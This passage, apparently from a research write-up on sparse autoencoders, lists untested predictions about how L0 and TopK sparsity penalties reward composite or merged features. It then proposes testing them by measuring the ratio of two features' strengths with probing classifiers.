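| L0 rewards several composites of one pair, each for a narrow range of proportions | None of these studies tests it |
| TopK rewards merging only on inputs with more than $k$ features | None of these studies tests it |

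Researchers could test the last three with existing autoencoders if they had a reliable way to identify composites. The ratio between two features' strengths is easier to measure. For example, a researcher could train one classifier for first letters and another for topics, then record how strongly each classifier's direction is present on tokens where both features apply. A nearly constant ratio would mean that merging reduces the L0 penalty by a larger fraction than the L1 penalty, and a widely varying ratio would mean the reverse.
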